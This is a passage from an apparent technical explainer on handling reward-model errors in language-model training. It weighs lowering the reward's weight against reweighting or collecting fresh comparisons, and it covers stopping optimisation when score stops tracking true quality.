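A lower global weight makes more sense in that second case, particularly if the developer can't afford new comparisons. It needs no extra models and protects against errors that nobody has identified. However, the language model also learns less from the scores that were right.

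Retraining is the better choice when the reward model is wrong even about answers on which it looks reliable. If the old comparisons include enough answers like the current ones, the developer can start by reweighting them, which requires no new judgements. Otherwise, the developer needs fresh judgements. When the original data were scarce, more comparisons of the old kind can also help a lot, as they did for Ono and colleagues. But if people are changing their behaviour to raise the score, retraining alone will leave the score's weight too high.

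When the slope of true quality on score approaches zero on the current answers, the developer should stop optimising or retrain the reward model. If the slope is still near zero after retraining, another round with the same kind of reward model is unlikely to help much.
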